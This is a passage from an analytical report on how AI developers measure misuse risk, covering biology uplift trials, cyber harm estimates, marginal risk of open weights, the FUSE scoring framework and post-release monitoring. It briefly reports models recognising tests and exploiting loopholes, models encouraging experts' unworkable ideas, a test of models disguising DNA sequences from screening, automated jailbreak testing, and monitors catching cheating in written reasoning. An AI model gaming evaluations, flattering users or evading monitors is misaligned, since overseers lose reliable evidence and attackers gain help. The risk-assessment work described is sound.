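Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help can't tell when it is wrong. Someone with a biology degree could catch more mistakes and ask more precise questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training may therefore gain more from a model than novices do.

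### Newer models and more skilled users

Anthropic has tested more skilled users. Hindustan Times reports that experts with doctorates who used Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than experts who had only the internet. But every plan contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives.

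Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI asked 20 people without a science education to spend five hours writing a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. Beam had beaten the expert reference score on the virology test by about 31 percentage points, but it hardly helped these participants.

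The trial was too small to support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. If even one novice in ten can do that well, a developer should worry more about that person than about the typical participant. The trial also had no group using only the internet, so it compared the two models with each other and couldn't measure uplift over existing tools.

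Some of Beam's zeros may reflect refusals. In a separate test, Beam refused 62.9% of the requests related to catastrophic biological harm, and further training could lower that rate.

Reflection AI has begun preparing laboratory trials for more capable models, and Active Site scheduled a second trial for later in 2026. But models change faster than researchers can run such trials. In the six months it took Active Site to publish its first results, developers released four new models with better biology skills.

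Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary tests, using the relationship between scores and uplift in earlier trials. Researchers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the estimate was worrying. This would be much faster, but working out the relationship requires results from many comparable trials, and laboratory trials are rare. The method would also work only if higher scores reliably led to more uplift, which is uncertain given the contrast between the virology test and the laboratory trial.

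### Measuring the outcome itself

Researchers who study persuasion can sometimes measure the outcome directly, because they can safely let people complete the whole task. Biologists can't do that with a dangerous pathogen, so they need a harmless substitute. In June 2026, AISI and the University of Oxford published a study of AI persuasion that measured real donations. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a questionnaire in which people say they have changed their minds, because donating costs them money.

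Persuading someone to donate is still different from causing political harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments. But participants in an experiment have agreed to pay attention. CSIS notes that a propagandist also needs an audience and a way to reach it, and a model that writes persuasive text doesn't supply either.

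### When scores overstate danger

Tests that leave out difficult parts of an attack overstate what people could do. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* mainly argues that making a biological weapon takes many steps, and all of them have to work. If there are seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds less than 1% of the time. Making one step certain would only double that chance. A model could therefore get a perfect score on one part of the work without making the attack much more likely to succeed.

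Obtaining materials and equipment is among the steps that tests most often omit. The participants in Active Site's trial had a fully equipped laboratory, so their completion rates are probably higher than those of people who would have to build one. The effect on uplift is less clear, because the trial also didn't measure any help that the models could have given with finding materials. Olvera thinks AI helps most with this step. A test that omits it can therefore overstate what people could achieve while understating how much the model would help them.

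Many tests also leave out the people and systems that try to stop an attack. For example, AISI's simulated 32-step network attack had no active defenders. In biology, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Reflection AI tested whether models could disguise such sequences from screening software, and the best model averaged 46.2%, as graded by three other models. Nobody placed an order with a real supplier, whose screening might have caught more of the sequences.

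### When scores understate danger

Small improvements can compound across the steps of an attack. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at each of Olvera's seven steps from 50% to 70%, a 1.4-fold improvement. The chance of completing all seven rises about tenfold, from 0.8% to 8.2%. An evaluator who tested each step separately might see seven modest results and no reason for alarm. This compounding didn't appear in Active Site's trial, where the estimated improvement for the three core tasks together was 1.32-fold. But so few people finished that the estimate is very uncertain.

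Scores can also miss harm that comes from scale. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign, which came to light through use of the product rather than a capability test. Attackers like these already know how to break into computers, so a model may help them mainly by letting them work faster or attack more targets. A trial that tests whether novices can complete one attack wouldn't measure that benefit. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' security analyses show that other criminals and state-linked groups also use AI in cyber operations.

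Several agents can also achieve more together than one alone, as they probably did in the Hugging Face incident. An uplift trial would have missed this too, because it measures what people do with a model, and no person was directing that attack.

Evaluators may also fail to think of a route to harm. Active Site's trial tested people doing laboratory work by hand, but Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory. Someone with access to such a laboratory would need much less manual skill. Few novices have that access today, so this route matters more for people who work in well-equipped organisations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically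 list how people could misuse their systems.

Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

More realistic tests can't remove all of this uncertainty. A team at Microsoft used AI to design 76,000 modified DNA sequences for dangerous pathogens, to show how such sequences could get past the screening of DNA orders. The team never made any of the sequences to check whether they worked, because it had been warned that doing so could look like an attempt to develop biological weapons.

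## Estimating harm under actual conditions of release

Even a well-run laboratory trial doesn't establish how many people will attempt an attack, how much damage each successful attack will do, or who will be able to use the model. Some researchers therefore want to combine test results with estimates of these factors. Anterola and colleagues proposed a way to do this in their July 2026 paper comparing the companies' cyber thresholds.

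### Attempts, success and damage

For each kind of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They do this for a world with the model and for a world without AI, and subtract the second result from the first. They then multiply the difference by an exposure factor, which depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if any customer can use the model over the internet. It is lower if the company restricts access, and higher if it publishes the weights, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections.

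Here is an invented example:

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | $10 million | $100 million |
| With AI, open to any customer | 1,500 | 2% | $10 million | $300 million |

The model adds $200 million of harm a year. If restricted access multiplies that by 0.1, the added harm falls to $20 million. If open weights multiply it by 3, the added harm rises to $600 million. The model would get the same score on a capability test in all three cases, but the largest harm estimate is 30 times the smallest.

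A single factor is a simplification, because restrictions stop some attackers more effectively than others. Anterola and colleagues assume that when a company admits only approved customers, the factor is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

### An estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed AISI's simulated network The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divided this among ten kinds of attack. For password phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion. They assumed that the model would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of these would succeed, adding $19.2 billion.

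Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimated the added harm as follows:

| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Approved customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

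The fourth row is closest to what Anthropic did when it gave the model to selected partners.

They compared these figures with $1 billion, the level of damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. To get below that level, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with open access. The comparison is rough because the law refers to a single incident, while the estimates add up a year of mostly small crimes.

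### How much of the estimate is assumption

Anterola and colleagues assumed the exposure factors and don't claim that any company's access controls achieve them. Every result rises or falls with the starting figure of $500 billion, which has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers also chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion.

Some of the inputs conflict. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculation uses a 60% chance of success, taken from the simulated network, which had no active defenders. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied the estimated chances of success for each phase of a similar attack, they got 8.4%, and they do not resolve the difference.

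A more basic problem is that the estimate hardly depends on the capability test. For a model that never completes the simulated network, the same calculation gives $49.9 billion of added harm, compared with $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. Most of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing and e-mail fraud, which don't require the skills in the test. Because the estimate is fifty times the reference level even for a model that fails the test, the calculation can't help a company decide which models to restrict.

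The total could be too high or too low. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from the most common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

On the other hand, the estimates include only the extra attempts that AI makes possible, although criminals who would have attacked anyway could use the model too. In the invented example, this method would include $100 million in harm from the 500 extra attempts but omit another $100 million from the original 1,000 attempts, which now succeed twice as often. If existing attackers in the six least sophisticated categories also reached the higher success rates, the estimate for Mythos Preview would rise to about $164 billion.

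Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards for any model that completes The Last Ones using no more than 100 million tokens per attempt. They don't base this proposed cyber threshold on the dollar figures. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they would also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But one lucky run could still meet this requirement, because with the type of interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.25%.

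### Where the method gives no number

Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to produce a numerical estimate. Security researchers can check estimates about cybercrime against decades of incidents, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack, but they can't check those estimates against real attacks. There is also no biology test that covers every stage, is still hard enough for the best models, and has been validated by several groups.

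The structure of the calculation is also uncertain. Olvera's example in the previous section multiplied the chances of success at seven steps, which makes sense if there is only one way to complete each step. If an attacker has three independent ways to complete a step, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An evaluator who considered only one would understate the risk.

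Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of AI progress instead. A model would cross their threshold if it made AI progress at least five times as fast as its past trend for at least three months. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests rose by 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. This was about 2.7 times the earlier trend, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold. Outsiders can repeat this calculation from published scores, but it doesn't measure how much harm faster progress would do.

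### The assumptions behind a capability threshold

With inputs this weak, a company might prefer a threshold based on capability alone, which is easier to measure than risk. Defenders of harm estimates reply that such a threshold relies on the same assumptions without stating them. Koessler and colleagues point out that any company releasing a model accepts some risk, and that it is unclear whether companies' capability thresholds keep that risk at an acceptable level.

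Suppose the company in the invented example would accept at most $50 million of added harm a year. Releasing the model to approved customers then makes sense only if the approval process cuts exposure to a quarter of the open-access level or less. A company that decides from the test score alone that restricted access is safe enough is still assuming something about exposure, but nobody can challenge the assumption because it isn't written down.

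This is a convincing reason to publish the assumptions, but not to base the decision to release a model on the resulting total. An exact dollar figure can look far more certain than the guesses behind it, and Anterola and colleagues haven't yet run the simulations that would turn their figures into ranges. Their 1.5% is more useful as a target for auditors, who could test whether a company's identity checks and monitoring cut exposure that far.

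### Marginal risk and open weights

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already possible without it, so the estimate depends on what the company counts as already possible. Anterola and colleagues compare a world with the model to a world without AI. A company could also compare its model with the models people can already use.

The idea became prominent in the debate over open weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps:

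1. Specify the threat model.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against this added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* applied this approach to published claims about the dangers of open models and found the evidence lacking in many cases. It also identified some new risks, such as people retraining models to make intimate images of specific people without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports using marginal risk because it helps keep restrictions in proportion to the danger.

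The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of the model in the invented example, and an equally capable model is already available to approved customers of another company. Comparing the two models' test scores would show no added ability, but publishing the weights could still add $580 million of harm a year, the difference between $600 million and $20 million. If people could already download an equally capable model, the added harm might be close to zero.

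For OpenAI's gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave added harm more weight than in the company's earlier releases, because OpenAI could do little once the weights were public. On a test of practical biology knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Leading open-weight models from other companies did about as well. The comparison with those open models matters more for the decision to publish, because anyone could already download them.

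Even a careful comparison of a model with existing tools describes its marginal risk only on the day of release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with improved reasoning. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if jailbreaks still work, and others can further weaken the model's protections by retraining it. The framework also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, so developers often lack the evidence to claim that marginal risk is low.

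### When the baseline rises

OpenAI applies the same reasoning to its rivals' releases in its Preparedness Framework. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI may also relax its own safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It reasons that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the total risk.

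Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework is narrower, since OpenAI would also have to confirm rigorously what the rival had done and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The main objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If every company accepts a model that adds up to 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies use different baselines and compare themselves with their rivals, so the total risk could grow without anyone noticing.

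A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, would reveal the growth. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs a current baseline, because withholding its model wouldn't remove rivals' models from the market. Companies could report both figures, using the current baseline for their own decisions and the fixed one to show regulators how far the total has risen. The fixed comparison will become harder to make as fewer people work without AI.

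### Three scores instead of one

*FUSE*, the framework mentioned at the start for making threat models part of the definition, avoids estimating total harm. Researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications published it in September 2026. They imagine an attacker with a general scientific education but no expertise in weapons, who can only send requests to a commercial model. *FUSE* measures three things about the model this attacker would use:

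- **Knowledge:** how well the model answers multiple-choice questions about a dangerous subject, with allowance for the difficulty of each question.
- **Resistance to misuse:** how well the model and its filters hold out while an automated attacker tries increasingly forceful approaches over several rounds.
- **Harmfulness:** how usable the dangerous content is when the model does comply, reported together with the share of requests that produce no such content.

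The researchers don't add these results together, which can be sensible because which model is more dangerous can depend on how persistent the attacker is. Suppose model A refuses 95% of dangerous requests but its answers score 80 points for harmfulness when it complies, while model B refuses 60% and its answers score 40. On average, a request to A yields 4 points of harm and a request to B yields 16, so B looks worse. But if each request has an independent chance of success, someone who asks A 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one 80-point answer, which is more harmful than any B gives.

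Researchers tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, on chemical and biological risks. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in their resistance to misuse, and the most resistant models did not give less harmful answers when they complied. Knowledge rose over time in every family, but resistance improved in only some. The harmfulness of the answers stayed within a range of 8.6 points.

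*FUSE* also separates refusals by the model from requests that the company's service blocks without a visible refusal. In the most extreme case, the service blocked 78.6% of requests this way. This distinction matters if the weights leak, because anyone running them wouldn't have to get past the company's filters.

Another AI model scored the answers. It ranked them in roughly the same order as three human experts did, but its scores on a 100-point scale averaged 23.8 points higher for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harmfulness. *FUSE* therefore uses the results only to compare models with each other. It tested cyber risks on just three models and left out agents that work alone for long periods, so the framework wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face incident. It also doesn't measure how many people attempt an attack or how much damage follows, so it could supply some inputs for a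 harm estimate but not replace one.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous capabilities, around Risk Reports and plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. The new policy relies less on test scores chosen in advance. Anterola and colleagues note that earlier versions named the tests that would show whether a model had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. For these weapons, the new policy instead calls for a convincing case that a model doesn't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

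One reason for the change was that Anthropic had come to see its written thresholds as a poor guide to danger. In April 2026, when discussing Claude Opus 4.7, it said that a literal reading of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons would cover many existing models, since they already gave experts "significant help". It didn't think those models posed the danger the threshold was meant to capture. An argument about likelihood can account for who has access to a model and which safeguards are in place.

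Anthropic also described safety as a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what several developers do. This helps explain the most disputed change, which concerns when the company would stop work. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies reword their safety policies, quotes the first version's commitment to pause training or delay releases if safety measures fell behind. The second version softened this commitment. Under version 3.0, when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, it requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

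The idea of marginal risk can be applied to developing a model. A pause by Anthropic would prevent less harm if a rival were about to build an equally capable model. But if every company reasons this way, none of them stops, and each can justify continuing by citing the others.

Anterola and colleagues criticise the loss of advance commitments. Anthropic now decides whether a model has crossed a biological threshold when it writes the report on that model, so outsiders can't tell beforehand what result would change its decision. They contrast this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which triggered additional safeguards under an existing cyber threshold in April 2026 even though it did worse than Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

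Anthropic's approach is better suited to estimating harm, because its reports can cover access and safeguards as well as ability. However, the company writes the argument in these reports after seeing the results, when it may already want to release the model. It could reduce this problem by stating beforehand which results would require stronger safeguards, then using the Risk Report to explain whether those safeguards are enough.

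### Evidence from monitoring

Once people are using a model, a company can replace some of its assumptions with measurements. It can measure how many accounts attempt serious misuse, how often jailbreaks work and how often banned customers return under another name. Anterola and colleagues also want audits of how many false identities pass a company's checks and how often attackers take over legitimate accounts. These results would help the company estimate the exposure factor from data.

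By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools. It also evaluates how easy each model is to monitor. A monitor is more likely to catch a model cheating if the intention to cheat appears in the model's written reasoning.

Monitors miss some attempts, so a company needs to estimate how many. Suppose it secretly sends 200 test attacks through ordinary accounts in one month, and its monitors catch 160, or 80%. If the monitors also catch 40 real attempts that month, the true number is probably about 50. This works only if real attackers are as easy to catch as the testers. If monitors catch only 20% of attempts by skilled attackers, 40 detected attempts would mean about 200 in total. The company therefore needs separate tests for each kind of attacker in its threat models.

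Monitoring can also reveal that a pre-release test has become outdated. Companies can watch for customers who get more out of the model than the testers did, then repeat the test using those customers' methods.

A company needs outside information to measure actual damage. It may see someone ask for help with ransomware without learning whether a hospital lost its files. Victims, insurers and police see the damage but may not know whether the attacker used AI. Anterola and colleagues expect the incident reports required by the EU AI Act and SB 53 to become a valuable source. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes procedures for investigating serious incidents and reporting them externally.

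A company that publishes a model's weights loses most of this evidence. It can still track publicly shared modified versions and reports of attacks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends continuous monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and new tests after material changes such as further training or better tools. Developers can use what they learn to warn defenders and decide whether to publish the next model's weights.
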